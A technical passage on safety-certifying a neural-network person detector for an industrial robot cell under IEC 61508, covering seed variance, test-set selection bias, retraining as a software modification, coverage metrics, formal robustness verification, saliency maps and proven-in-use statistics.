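| Keeping the implementation consistent with the requirements | No help | Three help partly |
| White-box verification, which examines the inside of the software | No help | Two help partly |
| Managing the quality of the process | Full help | None helps |

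The first column of ratings seems right. A reviewer can confirm from the documents that the team considered three architectures, chose one for stated reasons and trained it as planned, but can't tell from them which layers, if any, respond to a kneeling person. For SC 2, the adapted process can therefore provide evidence of managed development, but the team needs other evidence for the remaining activities.

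### Equally good scores and different behaviour

A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. Similarly, the equation $x+y=10$ has many solutions, such as 3 and 7 or 5 and 5, with no basis for choosing between them.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested how much such models differ. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They also ran the final stage of training 30 times for BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, using different seeds and starting weights. They tested all the models on ordinary ImageNet images, on strongly altered versions of them, and on ObjectNet,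 a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
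| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A model's score on ordinary images poorly predicted its score on altered ones, so the engineers couldn't have picked the robust models by choosing the most accurate. Two ResNet-50 models with practically the same accuracy still gave different answers on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

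Another of their experiments is closer to the robot cell. They trained ten models to detect eye disease in retinal scans, varying only the random start of the final stage. The models performed similarly on the camera types in the training data, but their performance varied more on a type absent from that data. The test set for the new camera type had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample didn't explain the difference (p = 0.007). If a supplier discontinues the robot cell's camera, a replacement could expose similar differences.

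The ImageNet images were altered at the highest of five strengths, so they exaggerate what a well-lit factory would produce. Newer evidence shows large differences between seeds for very small changes too. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, again changing only the seed. For 100 images per network, they tried to prove that no change to the pixels below a certain size could alter the answer. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. The share of images with a successful proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and the best and worst networks were 83 points apart.

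An image counted as unproved if the program found no proof within five minutes, so part of this spread may reflect how hard each network is to analyse. The networks were also tiny by current standards. Still, an engineer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to choose one of the ten over another.

### Arguing from a good process to a good model

Two careful teams would also write different programs for a light curtain, with different mistakes, and IEC 61508 has always accepted this. But a reviewer can compare each program with its specification and find a line that has 3 where the specification requires 2. The 50 ResNet-50 models all come from an equally good process. Their training records would differ only in the seed, and nobody could tell from the seed which model copes best with pixelation.

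A training record supports the claim that the team avoided the mistakes it knew about, but not claims about conditions that the training data and selection tests leave open. A good development process is weaker evidence of a good product for a learned model than for ordinary software, so the team has to compensate by testing the particular weights it delivers. D'Amour and colleagues call for stress tests, which include separate results for each subgroup of the data. The rows of the robot cell's trace table, such as dark overalls in dim light, are such subgroups. A fixed camera above a closed cell leaves fewer conditions open than a collection of photographs from the internet.

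The team can look for open conditions by training several detectors. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that a fairly small number of models gives a good estimate of how much equally accurate models disagree, provided that the engineers vary everything important, including the data. Its evidence includes employment records, so the number needed for images may differ. If the robot-cell team trains ten detectors and two miss people kneeling behind the base, the data don't determine whether a detector will find such people. The team should then collect more of these images, even if its chosen detector finds them all.

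Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that models can give the same answer on the basis of different features. For example, one detector may rely on helmets and another on shoulders. Both will find everyone in a test set where everyone wears a helmet, but the first may miss a visitor without one.

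Forcing the models to agree can even be harmful. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) reduced disagreement on several data sets while keeping competitive accuracy in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*. One of their methods corrects outliers, which are examples whose labels none of the good models can predict. In the robot cell, such an example may be a correctly labelled technician who is almost invisible against the floor. Changing the label to "empty" would make the models agree, but they would all miss the technician.

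### Choosing too often on the same test images

Under AMLAS, developers should create several candidate models, test them on internal test data and select the one that best meets the requirements. This is sensible, but the selected model's score on that data is biased upwards, because selection favours models that scored well partly by chance.

Suppose that 20 candidates all miss 1% of crouching people, far more than the robot cell allows but convenient for the arithmetic. The test set has 600 images of crouching people, so each candidate should miss about six. The team accepts a candidate with no more than three misses. A single candidate has a 15% chance of passing by luck. If the candidates' results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

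$$1-(1-0.15)^{20}\approx 0.96$$

On average, the best of the 20 will miss only two people, an apparent miss rate of 0.33%. On 600 new images it would miss about six. Similar networks tend to miss the same people, so this gap is usually smaller in practice, but it grows with every candidate the team tries.

Trying many seeds is a particularly easy way to get a lucky score. Le and Cao report that Jordan found in 2023 that seeds with better results on one test set did no better on average on a second, with a correlation of only 3.1%. In their own experiment on images of frost on Mars, the correlation between two halves of the test set fell as low as 31.1%. They consider it unsound to select the seed with the most proofs. Each proof concerns the delivered weights and stays true however the team chose them, but the proofs cover only 100 images, and the robot will encounter others.

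The choice of random seed also affects comparisons between architectures. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to claim one model is better than another. If the robot-cell team wants to justify a larger network, it should train both networks several times with different seeds and compare the two sets of results.

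The final check needs images that have not influenced any choice, like those SMIRK's independent team used. If the testers reuse the same images each time the model fails and is retrained, the verification set gradually becomes another selection set. The robot-cell team could record several sealed batches with different people in each, open one per attempt and move it to the development data if the model fails. The team should log how often it has used each set.

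### Retraining as a software modification

A year after delivery, the factory introduces green work jackets. The team wants to add 300 images of them to a training set of 40,000 and retrain. Under IEC 61508-3 this is a modification, and it begins with an authorised request that states the reason, the proposed change and the hazards it may affect. The team then analyses the change's impact. The 61508 Association expects this analysis to identify the affected software, documents and lifecycle phases, and the tests needed. The team then returns to the earliest affected phase and works forward from there. In this case, that phase is the requirements specification, because its clause on clothing has to cover the jackets.

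When a programmer changes one module of ordinary code, the team uses an impact analysis to limit re-verification to that module and those that depend on it. TR 5469 describes this approach as applicable to AI, and in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, whether the complete system needs revalidation depends on the impact of the change. Morikawa and Matsubara, however, think that nobody can analyse the impact of retraining in fine detail and that developers must therefore revalidate the whole learned system every time.

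Both views are reasonable if the analysis separates retraining from other changes to the detector.

| Change | What can differ | Tests to repeat, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a message in the event log | One code module | That module, those that depend on it, and regression tests |
| Lower the threshold | More images count as a person | Image quality (clause 8) and unneeded stops (clause 12) |
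| Raise the threshold | Fewer images count as a person | Image quality (clause 8) and misses in every condition (clause 11) |
| Convert the same weights with a new tool version | Scores shift slightly | A comparison with the unconverted network, then tests on the device |
| Add 300 images and retrain | Nearly every weight | All requirements on the learned model, then validation in the cell |
| Retrain on the same images with a new seed | Nearly every weight | The same |

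Lowering the threshold can't cause a new miss, because every image that was classified as a person still is. The team can calculate the effect of raising or lowering the threshold from stored scores, but after retraining it has to run the network again to get new scores.

The last row shows why a small change to the data may require full revalidation. The 50 ResNet-50 models had identical training data, yet any two of them disagreed on 16% of ordinary images. Retraining can therefore change how a detector behaves even with no new images, so the effect of adding 300 images isn't necessarily small just because they are less than 1% of the training set. Training images for one hazard also affect the others, so the team can't confine its tests to green jackets.

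Starting from the old weights and training only briefly on the new images would probably change the model less, but it would still need a full test. The ten eye-scan models shared everything up to the final stage of training and still differed on images from the new camera.

If the network structure, the inference software and the computer stay the same, full revalidation of the learned model can reuse the module tests, the analysis of the running time and the check that the camera can see every part of the floor. Rerunning stored test images mostly takes computer time. Sending people into the finished cell and recording new test images take more work. The team needs new images if its developers have seen which people the old model missed, because they may have chosen training images that resemble those cases.

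This is a good reason to plan modifications in advance. TR 5469 suggests defining a model change protocol during safety planning. The protocol lists the events that can trigger a change, such as planned updates, detected anomalies and changing demands, and the actions that follow. For the robot cell, it could allow one retraining a year, fix the training settings, name the person who approves the result, and require that the old weights stay available in case the new ones fail.

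It should also cover the time before approval. The green jackets are outside the tested conditions until the new model passes, so the factory has to keep anyone wearing one out of the cell or stop the robot by other means before they go in.

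## Verifying the trained model against its requirements

After every retraining, the robot-cell team has to check the new weights against all the requirements on the learned model. The techniques that IEC 61508-3 lists for these checks suit hand-written code, because a reviewer can read what the code does and a few well-chosen inputs can represent many others. The grades below are from the 2010 edition and apply to SIL 2.

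| Technique | Grade at SIL 2 | What it can show about the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Highly recommended | Whether the training choices were sensible |
| Walk-through or formal inspection | Recommended | Almost nothing, since nobody can read the weights |
| Control-flow and data-flow analysis | Highly recommended | That the calculation runs the same way for every image |
| Equivalence classes and boundary values, as black-box tests | Highly recommended | The answers for the images tried |
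| Tests that execute every statement | Highly recommended | That the code runs |
| Tests that take every branch | Recommended | That the code runs |
| Formal proof | Recommended | That an answer holds for every image in a small, exactly defined set |

### Review and static analysis

Salay and Czarnecki conclude that reviewers can't walk through a model that nobody can interpret. They also point out that reviewers could spot "bad logic" in a readable pedestrian detector without a specification, since everyone knows what pedestrians look like. So a better specification would not make the robot-cell network reviewable while its weights remain unreadable.

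Static analysis does better, at least for the arithmetic. Suppose the converted network multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds the products in a 32-bit variable. The largest possible product is 128 × 128 = 16,384, and the variable can hold up to 2,147,483,647, so a neuron would need about 131,000 inputs before the sum could overflow. An analysis program can count the inputs of every neuron and rule out an overflow for any image the camera could deliver, though the detector could still miss a kneeling technician for other reasons.

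Some static analysis findings are harder to use for a neural network than for hand-written code. A programmer can usually tell whether a line of code that can never run is a mistake, but nobody knows whether a network needed a neuron that is never active. Salay and Czarnecki describe this as a general limit of static analysis and formal verification, since people have to understand an implementation to interpret the findings.

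### Equivalence classes and boundary values for images

Equivalence-class testing is another name for input partition testing. Boundary-value tests add inputs on either side of the point where the behaviour should change. Both work well for the conventional parts of the detector. For example, the specification requires a stop below 200 lux, so code that compares a light reading with 200 needs tests just below and just above that value.

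Morikawa and Matsubara reject both methods for learned models, but testers can still use classes such as "kneeling, dark overalls, dim light" to organise their images. The classes ensure that every condition gets some tests, but they don't justify testing only a few images in each. If the network misses one kneeling person in 1,000, a tester who tries five images has a 0.5% chance of seeing a miss.

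The boundaries in the specification also differ from those in the network. Clause 2 covers adults from 1.40 m tall, but the network's answer need not change at that height. It changes where the network's score crosses the threshold, and nobody knows in advance which images lie at that boundary.

Testers can find the point at which a detector stops detecting a person by altering one image step by step. Suppose a kneeling technician scores 0.94 in the original image, 0.81 when the image is 10% darker, 0.58 at 20% and 0.46 at 30%. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector stops detecting the technician between 20% and 30%. If people can still see the technician at 30%, the detector has failed the image-quality requirement in clause 8. The result applies only to that image and that kind of change, so the detector might miss another kneeling technician at 12%.

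### Full code coverage with two images

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. Statement coverage is the share of statements that have run, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that have occurred. If the tests for a light curtain never run the line of code that switches off the output, the coverage report lists that line as untested.

A very small network shows why this works poorly for a learned model. Imagine a camera with only two pixels, one for each half of the floor, with brightness from 0 to 1. The empty floor has a brightness of 0.3. The network has two neurons. One subtracts the right pixel from the left, the other subtracts the left from the right, and each replaces a negative result with zero. This is the program:

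```
score = 0
for each neuron:
    total = weight_1 * left + weight_2 * right
    if total < 0:
        total = 0
    score = score + total
if score >= 0.2:
    stop the robot
```

| Image | Left | Right | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty floor | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Empty |
| Person in a light shirt on the left | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Stop |
| Person in dark overalls on the left | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | **Empty** |
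| Two people in light shirts, one on each side | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | **Empty** |

The image of one person in a light shirt is enough to execute every statement. One neuron gives 0.5 and the other gives −0.5, so both outcomes of the first `if` occur, and the score then triggers the stop. Adding the image of the empty floor completes branch coverage. Because each decision here has only one condition, these two tests also satisfy modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a stricter measure that requires each condition to affect its decision independently.

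Both tests pass, and the coverage report shows 100% on every measure. The detector still misses anyone in dark overalls and two people standing on opposite sides of the floor. The fault is in the weights, which compare the two halves of the floor with each other instead of with an empty floor. Code coverage doesn't reveal this fault because the program would run the same lines with better weights.

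Large networks need even fewer images for full coverage. ISO and IEC note in a comment in Annex A that deep networks typically have no branching statements, and graphics processors usually replace the negative values without an `if`. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, structural coverage is possible for the code that describes a model but less informative than for ordinary code, and covering the input space may be difficult. The robot-cell team should still measure coverage for the inference software, where it could reveal that no test was run with the lens covered.

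### Neuron coverage and its record

Researchers have looked for a neural-network equivalent of statement coverage for code. According to *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), DeepXplore, a testing system from 2017, introduced neuron coverage for this purpose. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines a neuron as covered if at least one test makes its value positive, and full coverage means that every neuron is covered.

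Two images, one of a person on the left and one of a person on the right, are enough to reach full neuron coverage of the two-pixel network, but the network still fails to detect two people who appear together. Larger networks are also easy to cover. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron, and reports finding unusual behaviour even after coverage was complete.

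Later measures are finer. One divides each neuron's range of values into sections and requires a test in each. Another, sign-sign coverage, adapts MC/DC by requiring tests in which a change in one neuron switches a neuron in the next layer on or off. According to *NPC* (2022), a coarse measure can overlook part of the network's decision logic, but a very fine one needs a huge number of images. It is also unclear whether activating another neuron produces any new kind of decision.

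A useful measure should at least give higher values to test sets that find more faults, and several experiments have looked for this relationship.

- *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the number of faults found by many test sets with their scores on neuron coverage, four refinements of it and two measures based on how unusual an input is. It concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.
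- *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images for VGG-16, an image classifier. Some images were adversarial, meaning that an attack program had altered them to make the network fail. The correlation between sign-sign coverage and the share of adversarial images was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer of them.

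The networks in these experiments are small by current standards, and altered images differ from images of the people a factory detector would miss. But a developer who offers neuron coverage as evidence needs some reason to think it predicts faults, and these results suggest it does not.

The design of neuron coverage measures is also unsettled. One group proposed eight requirements for a good coverage measure and found that only its own, called NLC, met them all. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) found that NLC doesn't qualify as a coverage measure, because its values have no upper limit and testers therefore have no fixed set of items to cover. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) extends this research to language models. The robot-cell team could use neuron coverage as a low-effort warning, since a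 neuron that no test activates may point to missing images, but it should not set a coverage target as an acceptance criterion.

### Proving that an answer doesn't change

Formal proof can cover more images than anyone could test. The property that researchers most often prove about image networks is local robustness. Let $x_0$ be an image and $c(x)$ the network's answer for an image $x$, here "person" or "empty". The network is locally robust at $x_0$ for a distance $\varepsilon$ if:

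$$\lVert x-x_0\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ c(x)=c(x_0)\quad\text{for every } x$$

The expression $\lVert x-x_0\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change in any single pixel. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, each pixel may become up to 0.1 brighter or darker, independently of the others.

A verifier is the program that attempts the proof. It usually starts by searching for a counterexample, an image within the distance that gets a different answer. If it finds none, it calculates limits on the output. For the person in a light shirt, the left pixel can be anything from 0.7 to 0.9 and the right pixel from 0.2 to 0.4, so the first neuron lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second stays at zero. The score is at least 0.3, above the threshold of 0.2, so the robot stops for every such image. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, pixels of 0.6 and 0.5 are a counterexample because they give a score of 0.1.

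The limits are sometimes too loose to show whether the answer can change. For the image of two people, with $\varepsilon=0.06$, each neuron can reach 0.12, and adding these limits gives a possible score of 0.24, above the threshold. But the two neurons can never be positive at the same time. The verifier can therefore split the problem into one part where the left pixel is at least as bright as the right and another where it is darker. The score is at most 0.12 in each part, which proves that the answer stays the same. This method of splitting and recalculating is called branch and bound.

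On large networks, the number of parts can grow until the verifier runs out of time. Better verifiers delay this by bounding each neuron's response between straight lines instead of fixed limits. In the two-person example, these lines give the limit of 0.12 without any splitting.

A proof of robustness from a sound verifier is a guarantee. If the verifier finds no proof, the network may still be robust, because the bounds may have been too loose, as *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes for its own method.

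### Results of the 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for these verifiers. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the main track had 3,373 problems on networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Its results differed greatly between groups of problems.

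| Problems | Network | Property | α,β-CROWN's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters, five inputs | Correct collision advice to aircraft over whole ranges of input | 139 proved, 47 refuted, of 186 |
| YOLO | Simplified object detector, 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still finds the object | 66 proved, of 72 |
| MetaRoom | Up to 7.4 million parameters | Same answer after a tiny camera movement | 93 proved, 6 refuted, of 100 |
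| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million parameters, 64 × 64 pixels | Local robustness | 139 proved, 38 refuted, of 200 |
| Certified training | Six networks trained to be provable | Local robustness | 27 proved, 11 refuted, of 60 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | Same answer after changes to between one and all 150,528 input values | 18 proved, of 18 |

These success rates are for selected problems, not arbitrary images. Proposers removed easy cases from several groups, and the certified-training group includes problems chosen because α,β-CROWN had failed to settle them within 1,000 seconds.

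The YOLO problems are the closest to the robot cell, but their designers, who also develop α,β-CROWN, replaced the main part of the YOLOv2 detector with a far smaller network. If a 52 × 52 image exactly covered the cell's 30 m² floor, each pixel would show about 0.011 m². The smallest visible part of a person that the detector must recognise, 0.02 m², would fill fewer than two pixels. A usable detector needs a finer image and probably a larger network. *LipSSD* (2026) describes formal verification of object detectors as limited in scope and not yet applicable to large detection models.

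The work is manageable if the robot-cell team can keep its network small enough. The YOLO problems had an average time limit of five minutes, so 600 test images would take at most 50 hours on one such machine. The team would have to repeat this after every retraining.

### Faults in the verifiers

A verifier could hide a fault in the network by wrongly reporting a proof, so under IEC 61508 it is a T2 support tool and needs evidence that it works. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, 58 from nnenum and one from the winner. These counts include invalid counterexamples, which waste time but don't hide a fault. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A record of no incorrect results would help to qualify a verifier, but it isn't enough by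 itself.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that attackers could exploit earlier programs for certifying the outputs of networks built to be robust. The paper presents a replacement written in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proves its code correct. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require branch-and-bound verifiers to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

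Even a verifier without faults can prove something that doesn't hold on the device, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic and computers round. An image whose score is very close to the threshold may get a different answer on another device. The robot cell's computer also runs a converted network with 8-bit weights. The team should therefore verify the converted network, or prove that the original network's score stays above the threshold by more than the conversion could change it. Comparing the two networks on test images doesn't establish that margin for untested images.

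### Why a robustness proof doesn't show that the network detects people

The verifier proved that the two-pixel network outputs "empty" for every image close to the one with two people, so the detector consistently misses them. Local robustness shows only that the output is stable, so a person still has to decide whether it is correct.

The distances are also small. For one group of networks in the competition, $\varepsilon$ was 1/255, one step of brightness in an 8-bit image. The camera movements in MetaRoom were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, less than many factory vibrations. A technician who turns round or kneels changes many pixels by far more than 1/255, so a proof for one image of the technician standing doesn't extend to an image taken a second later, after the technician has moved.

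The ACAS Xu results show that verifiers can prove stronger properties when engineers can state them. Those networks have five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can write a requirement such as "if the other aircraft is in this region, give this advice" and verify it for the whole region. For the robot cell, nobody can describe the region of all images that contain a person, so even a much faster verifier would have no such requirement to prove. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) likewise finds that current verification is limited to local robustness, and that networks are too opaque for global guarantees of correctness.

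Training a network to be provable can also leave its accuracy low. Ladner and colleagues list one network that, with $\varepsilon$ at 2/255, classified 83.5% of test images correctly and was both correct and provably robust on 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained for 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. These networks distinguish ten kinds of object, which is harder than deciding whether anyone is present, but a team that trains for provability should check that its network isn't failing to detect people.

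Some proofs are still worth having, including those for changes in contrast. *From Decoupled to Coupled* models these changes by multiplying every pixel by $1+c$ and clipping the results to the permitted range, so a verifier only has to consider values of $c$ rather than every combination of pixel changes. The robot-cell team could use this to prove that the detector still finds a particular crouching person for every $c$ from −0.2 to 0.2, which would cover part of clause 8 more thoroughly than testing a few altered images.

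### Explanations in place of code review

An explanation method is meant to show what led a network to its answer. Morikawa and Matsubara rated four such methods. In their ratings, LIME helps only with examining the inside of a model, and only partly. CORELS, which learns a list of if-then rules, helps partly with that and also with specifying requirements and checking that the model is consistent with them. Prototype Selection and MMD-critic, which pick out representative examples, help partly with requirements and consistency but not with examining the inside of the model.

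Developers of image models often use saliency maps, which colour the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced the output. A reviewer needs such a map to be faithful, which *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines as identifying all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. A map that highlights a technician's shoulders can look reassuring without meeting that definition.

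Looking at a saliency map can't establish whether it shows what the network relied on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes earlier tests in which some methods were insensitive to the network's weights, so their maps could not have revealed what the network had learned. In another test, researchers removed the highlighted pixels and retrained the network, and several methods did little better than choosing pixels at random. Other researchers changed the maps by altering the image in ways people couldn't see.

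Some methods pass such checks. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM++ maps highlighted the fingers. Randomising weights in the final part of the network made the maps almost uniform, so they depended on what the network had learned. However, the maps had only 14 × 14 cells and couldn't separate individual fingers. Over the robot cell's floor, each map cell would cover about 0.15 m², more than a standing adult seen from above. Such a map could show that the network responded to something near the person, but not whether that was the helmet or the shoulders.

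*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that accepted measures of faithfulness can also rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and calls this a practical problem for auditors. Two of its measures are sufficiency, which is whether the highlighted parts of the input alone preserve the model's score, and comprehensiveness, which is how far the score falls without them.

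Suppose a detector recognises a person if it sees either a whole helmet or both shoulders. One explanation highlights the helmet, and another highlights half the helmet and one shoulder. The helmet alone preserves the detector's score, so the first explanation scores higher on sufficiency. But removing the helmet changes nothing, because the shoulders are still visible. Removing the parts highlighted in the second explanation makes the detector miss the person, so the second scores higher on comprehensiveness. An assessor would have to choose a measure before deciding which explanation is more faithful.

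*DeepFaith* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing mathematically that one explanation can be the best possible under ten measures at once, provided that the methods for disturbing the image and comparing the results stay fixed. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are not among the ten, so this doesn't contradict the disagreement above. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) finds no consensus even on what the maps are for. Explaining why the output is "person" differs from explaining why it is "person" rather than "box", and most existing measures address only the first.

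*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) examines whether an explanation method is more faithful when it matches the way the network reaches its decisions. Progress of this kind would make saliency maps more trustworthy, but each map would still explain only one image, such as one technician in one position, whereas a reviewed line of code applies to every input. Reviewers would also have no reason to request a map for a missed detection that nobody has noticed.

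The robot-cell team can use saliency maps to get ideas for tests. If the maps keep highlighting the parked robot arm, the team can move the arm, photograph the same people again and see whether the detector still finds them. The detector's results on the new images are evidence whether or not the maps correctly showed what it relied on.

### What the team can prove, test or only sample

In the table below, "prove" means covering every case in a stated range. "Test" means a few measurements are enough, because engineers know from the code or the geometry how the untested cases will behave. "Sample" means the team can only try many cases and estimate the rest.

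| Clause of the specification | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Function | Sample | People enter the finished cell |
| 2–5. People, postures, clothing, occlusion | Sample | Separate results for each condition |
| 6. Minimum visible area | Test | A cylinder at points across the floor |
| 7. Light | Test the stop outside the range; sample detection within it | Readings on either side of 200 and 2,000 lux; images at several light levels |
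| 8. Image quality | Prove simple changes, if the network is small enough; sample the rest | Verifier results for stored images; altered images |
| 9. Response time | Prove the processing time; sample the time to recognition | Worst-case timing analysis; people entering the cell |
| 10. Reset | Prove or test | A few lines of conventional code |
| 11. Permitted misses | Sample | Entries under each condition |
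| 12. Unneeded stops | Sample | Hours of operation with the cell empty and locked |

The team can prove or test most of what the conventional code and the layout contribute. Clauses 1 to 5 and 11 are meant to ensure that the detector finds people, and the evidence for that comes from samples. An assessor will therefore want to know how many entries the team observed, how closely they resembled those in the factory, and whether such statistics can support a claim of SC 2 at all.

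## Claiming capability from past use, measured performance or combined channels

An assessor may decide that the learned model's development doesn't comply with IEC 61508-3, however good the test results are. The robot-cell team could then try to base its claim on records of earlier operation, an assessment of the model as existing software, a measured detection rate, or a second detector running alongside the first.

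### The conditions for proven in use

Clause 7.4.2.12 of IEC 61508-3 lets developers reuse existing software in a safety function if it meets the requirements of one of the standard's three routes and has a safety manual. For the proven-in-use route, the clause refers to Part 2, which excludes software from its scope. IEC dealt with this in 2016 by publishing TS 61508-3-1, a technical specification with explicit conditions for software at SIL 1 and SIL 2, a range that includes the robot cell's target.

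| Condition | Can the robot-cell detector meet it? |
|---|---|
| A description of the software that meets the standard's rules for requirements specifications, and covers its previous use | Perhaps, if the assessor accepts the twelve-clause specification |
| Documented operation with every combination of inputs, sequences and timings that will occur in the new use | No, if read literally |
| The same relative frequency of these combinations in the old and new uses | Only with records of how often people kneel, crouch and so on |
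| Identical hardware and demand profiles | Yes, for cells that are very much alike |
| Tests on the actual hardware, with an estimate of the confidence each one gives | Yes |

The second condition is the hardest to meet. A camera almost never produces the same image twice, so the detector will keep receiving input combinations it has never processed. IEC warns in a note that proven in use could be difficult to demonstrate for analogue input data, and brightness measured by a camera raises much the same problem. In another note, IEC suggests partitioning the inputs mathematically into groups. That works if the software treats every input in a group alike, but nobody can assume that a neural network does so for a group such as "people kneeling".

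The first condition means that the team still has to write a specification even if it has an operating record, because it can't count the detector's failures without knowing what the detector was supposed to do.

### How much failure-free operation is enough

Suppose an assessor accepts groups of images in place of exact combinations. The team then has to show enough operation. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with confidence $C$ that the rate is below $\lambda$, the team needs this probability to be no more than $1-C$, so:

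$$T=\frac{-\ln(1-C)}{\lambda}$$

The formula depends on the assumption that the people and lighting conditions that trigger a failure arrive more or less at random. This may be true, even though a detector with fixed weights doesn't itself fail at random.

The next table converts the hours into years for 500 devices that each run 4,000 hours a year, or 2 million hours a year in total. The lower limit is the half of the failure budget that the team reserved for the network.

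| Limit per hour | Confidence | Failure-free hours | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 95% | 3.0 million | 1.5 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99% | 4.6 million | 2.3 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 95% | 6.0 million | 3.0 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 99% | 9.2 million | 4.6 |

One dangerous failure raises the first figure from 3.0 to 4.7 million hours. In practice the team would probably need more hours than that, because it would have to correct the cause and start a new record.

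These periods look manageable for a successful product, but the team should be counting entries rather than hours, because the detector does nothing useful while the cell is empty. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses no more than one entry in 120,000, the team needs about 360,000 entries without a miss. At the entry rate assumed in the specification, 500 cells would again need three years. But the specification's limit applies to each condition separately. If only one entry in 100 involves someone kneeling in dark overalls, the same 500 cells would need 300 years to record enough entries for that condition.

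The team also has to know about every miss. Most people the detector misses will leave unharmed because the arm happened to be elsewhere, and nobody will report the miss. A fleet may therefore have had hundreds of failures with none reported. A switch on the cell door could count entries independently, so that the team can investigate each time the door opens without a detection.

Collecting the first record is also difficult, because the detector can't protect anyone until somebody accepts it. It could run in the background while a certified laser scanner stops the robot. This is a good way to gather evidence, but the scanner is a reference only for people it can detect. If both devices overlook someone behind the robot's base, comparing their logs won't reveal the miss.

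### Retraining and new sites

Morikawa and Matsubara consider proven in use acceptable for learned components in principle. As they read the standards, the program file and the processor must stay identical, and IEC 61508 requires a long history, for example a year or more. They rule out retraining under this approach. New weights are a modification, so the count of operating hours restarts at zero. If the team retrains once a year, its 500 devices collect 2 million hours per version, which gives only 86% confidence in the 10⁻⁶ limit even if no failures occur.

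A detector's record of past use can stop being valid evidence at a new site, even if the detector hasn't changed. For example, a network might detect every standing person but miss one kneeling person in 10,000. At a site where 1% of entries involve kneeling, it misses one entry in a million. At a site where maintenance staff kneel in 20% of entries, it misses one in 50,000, more than twice the permitted rate. IEC's condition about relative frequencies is meant to prevent this kind of transfer. For statistical evaluation, the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 likewise makes explicit the assumption that the test data sufficiently resemble the data in use.

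A manufacturer of identical packaging cells, where the floor, lighting and work clothes are always the same, might satisfy an assessor on this point, but a company that sells the detector for use in any factory would find it much harder.

### Assessing the model as existing software

Clause 7.4.2.13 covers existing software that somebody developed without following the standard. The developer has to assemble most of the evidence that compliant development would have produced:

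- a requirements specification for the new application, as precise as for any other safety software of the same capability
- design documents precise enough to show that the software meets it
- systematic verification and validation, with documented testing and review of all parts of the design and code
- evidence that functions the application doesn't need can't interfere with safety
- evidence that the developer has identified all credible failure mechanisms and dealt with them
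- a fixed configuration, including the hardware and software on which the program runs

This route is sensible for an open-source library that multiplies matrices. Reviewers can read the code, testers can compare its results with exact ones, and the developer can remove functions that the detector never calls. But the required review of all parts is impossible for the weights, both during development and afterwards, and nobody can list every reason why a network might miss a person.

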